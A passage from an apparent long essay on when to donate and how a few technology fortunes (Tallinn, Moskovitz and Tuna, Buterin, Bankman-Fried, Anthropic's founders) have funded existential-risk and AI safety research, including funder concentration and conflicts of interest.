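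The best time to give also depends on other donors. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models several people who fund the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the more patient ones spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. Early in the Covid pandemic, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that patient donors should probably still hold back, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were happy to pay to limit it.

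He made an exception for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. Extinction would be the clearest example, so a patient donor who thinks the next few decades are unusually dangerous has a reason to spend now. It is harder to say how quickly the opportunities are changing. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

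### How beliefs about AI change the terms

Tallinn said in 2018 that he thought the human economy would quite likely not survive the arrival of human-level AI. In that case, he saw no point in having as much money as possible when money became meaningless. He admitted that he might be wrong, but concluded that he should give more, and sooner.

His argument raises h. If a donor sees a one-in-three chance that AI will make money useless within ten years, that adds about 4% a year to the 3% risk from other causes. The product then falls to 0.978 even if k is zero, so the donor should give now. A donor who puts the chance at one in a hundred adds only 0.1% a year and should still wait.

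AI could also raise the investment return, i. A donor who expects shares in AI companies to return 15% a year gets a product of 1.07 even with the higher risk, so the calculation favours waiting. But waiting works only if AI makes shareholders rich without making their wealth irrelevant, and if the donor sells the shares while the money can still buy something useful.

For AI safety research, k may matter most, because research on making a dangerous system safe is worth little once someone has built it. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that later researchers would have better tools, which was a reason to wait. That reason is weaker now that researchers can experiment on capable models, especially for a donor who expects superhuman AI soon.

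For 2024, the last year of his pledge, Tallinn owed $42 million, the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price of $2,100. He reports funding $51 million of what he calls endpoint grants, about a fifth more than he owed, plus $2 million for administration and software. Because the pledge used the lowest price, a brief peak in ether couldn't commit him to more than he could afford. He kept giving after the pledge ended, making over $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promising at least $10 million for that year's SFF round.

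### Gates's closing date

Gates originally planned for his foundation to close 20 years after his death (Miolene, 2025, *Bill Gates commits most of his fortune to Gates Foundation, closing 2045*). In May 2025 he announced that it would instead close on 31 December 2045 and that he would give away virtually all his wealth through it by then. He wrote that there were too many urgent problems to hold on to money that could help people, and that he was determined not to die rich. He told the New York Times, "We're not trying to steward our money for some weird legacy thing" (quoted in RBC-Ukraine, *Bill Gates announces 2045 closure of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*).

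Children will probably still be dying of preventable diseases in 2060, and a larger fund could save more of them then, so urgency alone doesn't determine when to give. Gates's choice makes more sense if lives are cheaper to save now than later, as MacAskill suspects. This argument, unlike Tallinn's, doesn't depend on money losing its value.

Health Policy Watch's *Gates Foundation to Spend $200 Billion on 20-Year Path to Closing Down* reports that Gates expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by 2045, twice what it gave in its first 25 years, though the total will depend on markets and inflation. PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025) puts his promised gift at $107 billion and the existing endowment at $77 billion, a total of $184 billion.

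At that size, the foundation may struggle to spend all its money on time. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues report in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that the foundation's chief executive plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year until it closes. If the $184 billion earned 5% a year after inflation, the foundation could spend $9.2 billion a year forever. At that return, it would still have more than $150 billion in 2045 if it spent $10 billion a year, and it would have to spend nearly $15 billion a year to finish on schedule. Unless returns are poor, it will have to raise its budget a great deal or close later than planned.

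### Giving before other donors arrive

Jeff Kaufman runs a project to detect pandemics early and usually gives away half his income. In December, he argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) that donors who share the outlook of many Anthropic employees should give before those employees can sell their shares. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. If she splits it evenly, the second $100,000 adds 1% to next year's budget. If she gives it all this year, the second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget. Charities also need time to expand, so early money can prepare them to use the later money well.

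In the rule, the new donors raise k. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the charity's budget, a dollar next year does only about a ninth as much good as one this year. With i at 5% and h at 3%, the donor should then give now even if the new money has only a one-in-fifty chance of coming. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed tenfold jump, and one reader replied that such a jump across effective altruist causes would take $9 billion in 2026.

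The new money might also never come. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, take years to go public, or have employees who wanted to fund other things. Kaufman's readers added that many people who become rich keep money they once meant to give away, and one guessed that there was a 50% chance the company would never go public. By November 2026 its shares had a price for the public offering, which removes that last doubt, but the company could still fail and its employees could still keep their money or fund other things.

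The argument also works only for causes that the new donors will support. A group that campaigns to pause AI development can't expect much from the staff of an AI company, so the argument gives its supporters no reason to donate early. And if large funders also expect the new donations, they can spend more now, until an extra dollar does as much good this year as next. Good Ventures seems to be doing this. When MacAskill wrote, it was giving away just over $200 million a year from potential assets of $11 billion, or about 2%. Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is Good Ventures, expects to commit about ten times as much in 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations and AI alone.

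Kaufman followed his own advice in 2025, when he and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81%. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he writes that they did this mainly because they thought the world was in a critical period for preventing a disaster from AI, and less because of the donations expected from others. The main reason would favor giving early even if no other donors were on the way.

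### How fast signatories of the Giving Pledge pay out

Signatories of the Giving Pledge may keep their promise during their lives or in their wills, so none can miss the deadline while alive. In July 2025, Collins and colleagues, who campaign for tighter charity law, estimated how much the first American signatories had given. Of the 57 who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and they had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth. Only Laura and John Arnold had given away half.

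The 32 gave money away more slowly than their fortunes grew. Even after their donations, their combined wealth was 166% higher than in 2010, adjusted for inflation, or about 6.7% growth a year.

Collins and colleagues divide a donor's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the donor's present wealth. This makes early givers look less generous than they were. Someone who gave away half her fortune in 2010 would score only 21% if the other half then grew as fast as the group's wealth. Some gifts are also missing, because donor-advised funds and limited liability companies don't have to disclose them. But neither problem could explain the lowest figures in the table, which applies the same formula to technology signatories.

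| Signatory | Company | Year signed | Given | Remaining wealth | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie Scott | Amazon | 2019 | $19 billion | $24 billion | 44% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | Microsoft | 2010 | $58 billion | $136 billion | 30% |
| Steve and Jean Case | AOL | 2010 | $142 million | $2.3 billion | 6% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | Facebook | 2010 | $9.8 billion | $243 billion | 4% |
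| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | 2012 | $8.4 billion | $364 billion | 2% |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle | 2010 | $1 billion | $162 billion | 0.6% |

Scott has since given away $26 billion, about 49% of her wealth, and has $27 billion left. Her gifts go to working charities, but about 80% of what the 2010 signatories gave went to private foundations, which may hold the money for years. Steve Case, for example, put nearly all his gifts into his own foundation. Over five years, the foundation paid its trustees more than $717,000, and in the last three of those years it made one grant, of $10,000.

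Waiting has sometimes left donors with more to give because their shares rose sharply, but few donors can count on picking such shares. John Doerr, an early investor in Google, and his wife Anne put shares worth $34 million into their foundation between 2001 and 2016. Many of the shares were in fast-growing companies such as Amazon and Google, and the foundation has been able to grant about $583 million and still hold $227 million.

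The Doerrs couldn't take those shares back once they had given them. Most of the wealth in the table still belongs to the signatories, who can change their minds, which increases h. MacAskill proposes putting the money into a donor-advised fund, because the donor can't take it back. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Gates, signed the Pledge in 2010 and died in 2018 with $20 billion, having given away $2 billion. His estate gave almost $1 billion more to his foundation, which his sister now runs. By 2025 it was still unclear whether she would give away enough of the rest to keep his promise.

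## How a few donors shaped existential-risk research

Existential-risk research has never had a broad base of donors. It has grown whenever another technology funder took an interest, and researchers have had to change their plans whenever one left. By contrast, if one signatory of the Giving Pledge broke a promise to a malaria charity, governments and thousands of other donors would still pay for nets.

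### Institutes before there was a field

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Thiel was its best-known early donor. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that he offered $100,000 in 2006 to match other people's gifts, supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, and gave over $1,627,000 in all. That website is a weak source for the total, and MIRI's own *Transparency and Financials* confirms only that Thiel's foundation gave at least $500,000.

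The money let Yudkowsky, who has no degree, work full-time on a subject that no university department covered. It also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute first held with Stanford in 2006. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind used the Summit to reach Thiel, who became one of their first investors. The institute, a charity worried about superhuman AI, had unintentionally helped a leading AI company find money. It sold the Summit in 2012, became MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research.

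Tallinn has given MIRI $1.6 million in his own name, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has given another $3.4 million. But he probably influenced the field more by helping to found new institutes. In 2012 he, Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The centre allowed young researchers to study human extinction within academia, and it covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, whose endowment comes from an older fortune made in soap, gave £10 million for a related Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, with Price as its director.

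In 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which brought AI developers together with people who feared the technology. FLI organised the Puerto Rico conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind in early 2015.

### From Musk's gift to Open Philanthropy

Days after that conference, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. About $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy.

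The average grant was about $190,000, enough to employ one junior researcher for two or three years. The programme mattered mainly because it attracted computer scientists with ordinary university posts. They proposed work on questions such as how a machine could infer what people value, which they could do alongside their other research. Musk didn't go on to fund the field at that rate, and in December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI. Without another donor, many of the 37 teams would have had nowhere to apply when their grants ran out.

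In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which is led by Stuart Russell and trains doctoral students in AI safety. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises the US government on AI and other technologies. People who wanted to work on the risks of AI could now do so in computer science or in Washington, while ten years earlier they had few options beyond a small charity in California.

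Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012, a total of $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Tallinn gave in his own name. By the middle of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given over $14.7 million of that and SFF had given MIRI nearly $900,000, according to EA Forum. MIRI's funding has since shifted from one technology fortune towards another, with Open Philanthropy giving about $1.2 million more and SFF about $2.5 million more.

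In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said its early support for AI safety had contributed to public awareness of the risks. As an example, it cited a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement, and many leading researchers signed it. But ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier, and some signatories would probably have spoken out anyway.

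### Half a billion dollars from a joke coin

Cryptocurrency brought in a new kind of donor, whose wealth could multiply within months. In August 2020 the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a joke coin, sent half of all the coins to Buterin, hoping he would never sell them. The following May, Buterin gave a tenth of the coins available on the market to a fund for Covid relief in India. The price fell by 33%, cutting the coins' quoted value by nearly $4 billion, and two other joke coins he gave away fell by 44% and 57% (Fortune, 2021).

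Quoted values are a poor guide to how much gifts like these will raise. A coin's price comes from its latest sales, which are usually small, and a charity that tries to sell trillions of coins at once will drive the price down. Buterin gave another large block of Shiba Inu to FLI, which valued it at about $665 million. He expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for it, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became…* (2026). FLI got roughly $500 million, at least 20 times what he expected.

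A donor who expects to give $25 million may ask fewer questions than one who knows he is giving $500 million. An accident of timing made FLI one of the richest organisations in the field. It started fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and young researchers, then turned increasingly to political advocacy. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. According to Manifund, FLI lists only eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million, and in autumn 2026 it stopped accepting applicants for the doctoral fellowship while it reconsidered the programme.

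### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised more than any of these donors. His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. That $1 billion is nearly twice what all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025, although the Future Fund also supported other causes.

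By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had announced 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $34 million was for effective altruism itself, $30 million for work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes, and $20 million for AI. The fund tried to give money quickly. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising, and it usually approved their choices within three days. It also invited anyone to apply within three weeks, received over 1,700 applications and funded 69. Some grants went to organisations close to the fund's own staff. Fortune (2022) reported $15 million for Longview, which listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the fund's adviser MacAskill as advisers.

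FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's team resigned as the company failed. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were devastated that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." Some people had left secure jobs to start organisations, relying on that money. They now had to compete for grants with one another and with everyone already in the field.

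Groups that had already received their grants could also lose the money. US law often lets the people who manage a bankrupt company's remaining assets reclaim gifts from the preceding years to repay its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, returned $26,786,503, which equalled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates*). *BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also gave back all its FTX money.

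Grants are much harder to return once spent. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. When FTX failed, Lightcone had spent nearly all of about $4 million in grant money. It offered the bankruptcy estate most of its remaining cash and other assets, but the estate refused.

Investigators from the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Robinson nevertheless announced that its projects would become separate organisations, because the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of housing them in one organisation much clearer. FTX's failure left existential-risk research with less money, effective altruism with a looser structure, and Moskovitz and Tuna with even more influence.

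### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of AI safety funding in 2025, or about 69% by its own, narrower count of its grants. Its share for 2026 is less certain. If every funder gives what Manifund expects, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, its share will be 54%. If Coefficient Giving gives only the roughly $527 million in grants that outsiders can trace, and the others give as expected, its share will be about 38%. The most defensible estimate is therefore around 70% for 2025, and the share will probably fall in 2026.

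Newer funders account for the fall. Manifund lists Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million this year, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised €50 million over three to seven years.

These shares understate how many people depend on the largest funder, because some of its money reaches them through other organisations. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, made over 1,200 small grants in 2026. Manifund lists it as a separate funder, but Coefficient Giving granted it $25.6 million in 2025 and has since handed it a programme for people changing careers. Coefficient Giving also funds some of the research that people use to judge how urgent the problem is. The *Support Us* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures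 progress in AI, lists over $34 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

When one donor provides most of a field's money, the field grows and shrinks with the value of that donor's investments. If a donor that provides 72% of the funding halves its giving and nobody else changes theirs, the field loses 36% of its income, regardless of the quality of its research.

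Having several technology donors gives the field only limited protection, because their fortunes tend to rise and fall together. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell from about $380 in September 2021 to about $90 in November 2022. Ether fell from over $4,800 to about $1,200 over almost the same period, and FTX failed at the end of it. Moskovitz, Buterin and Tallinn therefore all had less to give just as Bankman-Fried's money disappeared. Earlier in 2022, Open Philanthropy had cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations from $500 million to $350 million because its main funder's assets had lost value. After FTX collapsed, it paused most new commitments to longtermist causes until the end of January 2023 while it worked out how much more selective to be.

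A donor can reduce these swings by spending a small part of a large fortune each year. Someone who gives away 2% a year can keep giving the same amount after losing half her wealth, at least for a while. Moskovitz and Tuna now give away a much larger part, so a long fall in share prices would probably affect grants sooner.

### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they felt more convinced about. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

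Good Ventures had no full-time employees and relied on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for research, so the time and conviction that had run short were mainly Moskovitz's and Tuna's. Neither organisation published a list of the areas it was leaving. People who worked in the affected areas said they included wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Lightcone also lost its support.

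Just 5% of a large foundation's giving can make up most of a small charity's income. Several grantees described the effects of Good Ventures' funding shift in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, and *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* gives figures for one of them.

| Group | Work affected | Importance of the funder | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
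| Shrimp Welfare Project | Stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter | 80–90% of income | The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Research on wild animals' welfare | About half of its budget | Planned to cut its own grants to researchers from $2 million to $670,000; the Navigation Fund later filled the gap until the end of 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on invertebrates, wild animals and digital minds | Paid for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals | Found money for insects through 2026, but not secure funding for the rest |
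| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and other projects | One of its biggest funders | SFF continued to support it |

Most of this work survived only because another technology donor stepped in: Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Support from his foundation, the Navigation Fund, for the first three groups in the table was due to last only until the end of 2026. He has also been an unreliable alternative source of money for AI safety. According to Manifund, his foundation once said it was giving $20 million a year to that cause, but the money does not seem to have arrived.

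Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over the work it left, and that this would make the field more resilient. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks, and apologised to the grantees for the surprise. Open Philanthropy was already close to spending as much as Good Ventures wanted it to, and it began to look for other donors to advise. Berger describes this as a major change of direction in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

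Moskovitz wrote in the discussion under Berger's post that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he had wrongly assumed his energy, attention and political influence were unlimited too. Each unusual grant used up some of these, because people held him responsible for it. He said he had considered insect welfare, for example, for a long time without being persuaded. He wrote of the rationalist community around LessWrong, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

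In a fundraising appeal that Pollock quotes at length in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us…*, Lightcone claims that most of Open Philanthropy's existential-risk staff thought LessWrong well worth funding. If so, one couple's discomfort outweighed the judgment of their expert advisers. But the break wasn't entirely sudden. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* shows that a year earlier it had given Lightcone $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and some exploratory projects.

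Some of these decisions didn't last. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, about 16 months after it stopped. In 2026, Moskovitz became the second funder of SFF's main round, adding $29.03 million to Tallinn's $34.10 million. He also agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform announced by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka. But researchers can't put their careers on hold while a donor reconsiders, and those who left the study of digital minds in 2024 may not have come back.

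### How applicants adapt

A funder can influence research without refusing anything. Suppose a researcher thinks project A would do two units of good and project B one, but that the main funder has a 10% chance of supporting A and a 50% chance of supporting B. Applying with A would do 0.2 units of good on average and applying with B would do 0.5, so she applies with B. If other researchers reason the same way, the funder receives many proposals like B and may conclude that experts prefer such projects.

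Direct evidence of this is scarce, because nobody keeps a record of proposals people decided not to write. Habryka argued in a comment on Berger's post that Good Ventures had ruled out particular methods, associations and conclusions, rather than just narrowing its priorities. Moskovitz accepted a critic's report that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", but said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

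Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, another scheme meant to bring in more donors. Another reader thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for such schemes himself, since he was the one who wanted to give the money. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. If Habryka's account is right, the field depended on one funder partly because of that funder's own advice.

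Politics provides the clearest case. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund American groups on the right. One reply called the claim false. Another pointed to a 2021 grant to the criminal justice programme of the American Conservative Union, but that grant does not settle whether Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund such groups' work on AI policy three years later. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was "now open to considering a wider range" of right-of-centre work on AI policy. This strongly suggests that there had been a limit before, which gave conservatives who wanted to write about AI risk a reason to choose another subject.

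SFF also limits what it will fund. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommended grant from one researcher over public statements that it found contrary to its values. The company that runs its process doesn't want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That standard is vaguer than a refusal to fund calls for violence, which most people would expect from a donor, so a cautious applicant will avoid even some work that SFF would fund.

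### Dissent, ideology and private power

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined longtermism, the hope of using technology to transcend human limits, and a form of utilitarianism that favours very large future populations. Few people hold these views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it dangerous for a small, unrepresentative group to decide which threats to everybody deserve attention. They wanted the field to use more varied methods and make such decisions more democratically.

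Cremer wrote separately that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some colleagues had worried that funders would stop supporting them or their institutes if the paper came out. Their worry doesn't show that any funder would have punished them, but such fear can keep researchers silent even when it is unfounded. Habryka's experience is evidence on both sides. He lost Good Ventures' money in 2024 and told Moskovitz that its grants as a whole were "quite bad for the world", yet two years later Moskovitz helped to fund his platform.

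Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to 20th-century eugenics and argue that the same ideas, and often the same rich men, are behind both the race to build human-level AI and the campaign to make it safe. In their view, both divert money from people whom AI systems already harm. They think engineers should build systems with narrow, defined purposes, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

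Thiel and Musk each helped both an AI safety charity and a leading AI company, which gives this argument some support. But where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true, and the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, while others in the bundle are racing to build it. The point about testing is stronger, and many safety researchers would accept it.

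Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, objects to large foundations of every kind. In *Just Giving* (2018), he describes them as an exercise of power by people nobody elected. Voters can dismiss a government and customers can leave a company, but neither can do anything about a foundation, even though its tax advantages cost the public money. The exits of 2024 fit his description closely, because two people reconsidered their priorities and the researchers affected could only comment on the announcement.

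Reich argues that the best justification for letting foundations exist is that they can pay for experiments that might take decades to succeed, since they don't have to win elections or make profits. His condition is that democratic institutions later judge the results and adopt the ones that deserve it.

This defence seems to suit existential risk unusually well. Companies can't sell protection to people who haven't been born, and governments have often ignored the subject. Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. But governments spent heavily on ordinary epidemics and the control of nuclear weapons, so the argument is strongest for AI and the worst engineered pathogens.

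Governments have begun to take over some of the work, as Reich's condition requires. In 2023 the United Kingdom gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI that became its AI Security Institute. Manifund mentions a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, which the institute runs with money from philanthropists and AI companies. It also mentions a programme by two American government research agencies to make AI easier to interpret and control. But donors also fund groups that lobby these governments, so the public bodies that are supposed to judge the experiment get much of their evidence from people the donors support.

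Defenders of the present system can also point out that the donors disagree. Tallinn wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Thiel turned against the cause he once supported, and in lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as an example of an Antichrist who would stop all science. When Good Ventures dropped Lightcone, SFF kept it going. Such disagreement protects a researcher whose work appeals to at least one rich person. A critic like Cremer, who wants to take decisions away from rich people altogether, can expect less protection.

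Fields can also depend on one foundation whose money comes from outside technology. The MacArthur Foundation, whose endowment comes from insurance, was among the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons until it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Funding alone can't keep an institute open. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had several rich supporters, but the Oxford faculty that housed it stopped it from raising funds and hiring from 2020, and it closed in 2024.

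### Without these donors

The strongest argument that research on AI risk would have appeared without these donors is that advances in AI would have prompted it. Once chatbots could write working code and convincing falsehoods, companies had commercial reasons to control them and professors had reasons to study how they fail. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, began to warn of extinction in 2023 because of what he saw AI systems do. On this view, the donors brought the field forward by perhaps ten years. That mattered a great deal if the early ideas were useful, but very little if later researchers would have had to start again, as Karnofsky suspected in 2011.

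Biosecurity would also have existed without these donors, because the US government spent billions on it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. But its researchers might have focused less on pathogens capable of ending civilisation, which are a small part of what public health agencies worry about.

MIRI's accounts give a rough idea of what the field could have raised from ordinary supporters. It has had 4,813 contributors, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $15.9 million. In 2025 it held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that individual supporters gave $1.8 million and that matching gifts raised this to $3.4 million. MIRI called this the strongest fundraising result in its history. A few major donations then helped to roughly triple its reserves. A field that relied on ordinary supporters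 would probably have been much smaller, even in a year when newspapers wrote constantly about AI.

The world might have been no worse off with a smaller field. Thiel's investment helped start DeepMind, Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what DeepMind might do, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. If these companies brought dangerous AI closer, the donors who feared it most may have done more to hasten it than to prevent it. But the opposite may be true if other companies would have built similar AI within a year or two, with less interest in safety.

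Researchers could use the Future Fund's grantmaking to partly test what one more grant achieved in a field that already had institutes, journals and other funders. The fund rejected over 1,600 applications in 2022 and then failed to pay some of the grants it had promised. Researchers could compare what applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly missed have done since. They could also compare people who received their money before November with those who were still waiting for it. Nobody can run the same comparison for 2006 or 2015, when the field's existence could depend on a single gift.

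## When money made from AI pays for work on its risks

By December 2026, some of the largest sums ever promised to charity came from companies building the technology that AI risk researchers fear. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the flotation price, and the OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year and put a tenth of that into AI safety, they would spend about $560 million a year on it, roughly what all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. If those funders kept giving the same amount, about half of the field's money would come from people whose wealth depends on an AI company.

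### How the conflict works

Some work on AI risk could lower the value of a donor's shares in an AI company. A campaign for a pause might keep the company from selling its next model, a strict law might delay the model, and a critical audit might drive customers away. The donor therefore has a financial reason to prefer other work on the same risk, such as research that makes the company's products more reliable.

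Suppose a donor with $10 billion of shares considers giving $10 million to a group that campaigns for a strict law. The gift would raise the chance that the law passes by half a percentage point, and the law would cut the value of the shares by 20%. The expected loss on the shares is 0.5% × 20% × $10 billion, or $10 million, so the gift costs this donor $20 million in total, twice what it would cost someone with no shares. For a donor with $100 billion of shares, the total would be $110 million, eleven times the gift itself.

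A promise to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict. Each Anthropic co-founder holds roughly 243 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the flotation price of $83, a founder who gave away 80% would still keep about $4 billion. If the price fell by 20%, that founder would lose about $800 million personally and have $3.2 billion less to give. Even a founder who didn't care about personal wealth could regret losing the $3.2 billion, because it might have bought many mosquito nets.

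This can happen without bad faith, because donors choose between projects on weak evidence and a slight preference can decide the matter without their noticing. Employees who stay at Anthropic long enough to build up large shareholdings are also more likely to believe that the company does more good than harm, since people who think nobody should build superhuman AI seldom apply and some who grow more worried leave. One who left was the researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that superintelligence could escape human control.

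Federal rules could hurt AI companies' profits if they slowed the release of new models or forced companies to change how their products perform, according to Reuters in Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*. A pause would probably cost far more. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* puts Anthropic's contractual obligations at about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. Anthropic could end some of these contracts early, but it needs fast-growing sales to pay for the rest.

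Some rules might raise an AI company's value, by burdening smaller rivals or by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI. AI wealth also funds both sides of the political argument over regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The New York Times reported that the couple later backed out of giving another $25 million. Owning AI shares evidently doesn't determine a donor's view of regulation. But a gift to a group that favours safeguards in general doesn't show whether such donors would fund measures that would seriously reduce their own company's sales.

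### Anthropic's promises

Newspapers often add together money that donors have promised, money they have handed over and money that charities have received. In Anthropic's case, nearly all of the money has only been promised so far.

The company sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided on amounts, dates or recipients.

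The value of the pledge changes with the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private price. A month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.4 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, closed at $82.79 on 25 November and then recovered.

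The founders have agreed not to sell most of their shares for a period after the flotation. This lock-up may last until November 2027, though it could end earlier, and they may be able to sell some shares around the middle of that year. But they could give some money now, because each sold shares worth about $280 million in the flotation, for a combined $1.96 billion before costs. If they gave 80% of that cash, it would come to nearly $1.6 billion, almost three times what the AI safety field received in 2025.

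Employees may give sooner than the founders. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who use donor-advised funds will have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

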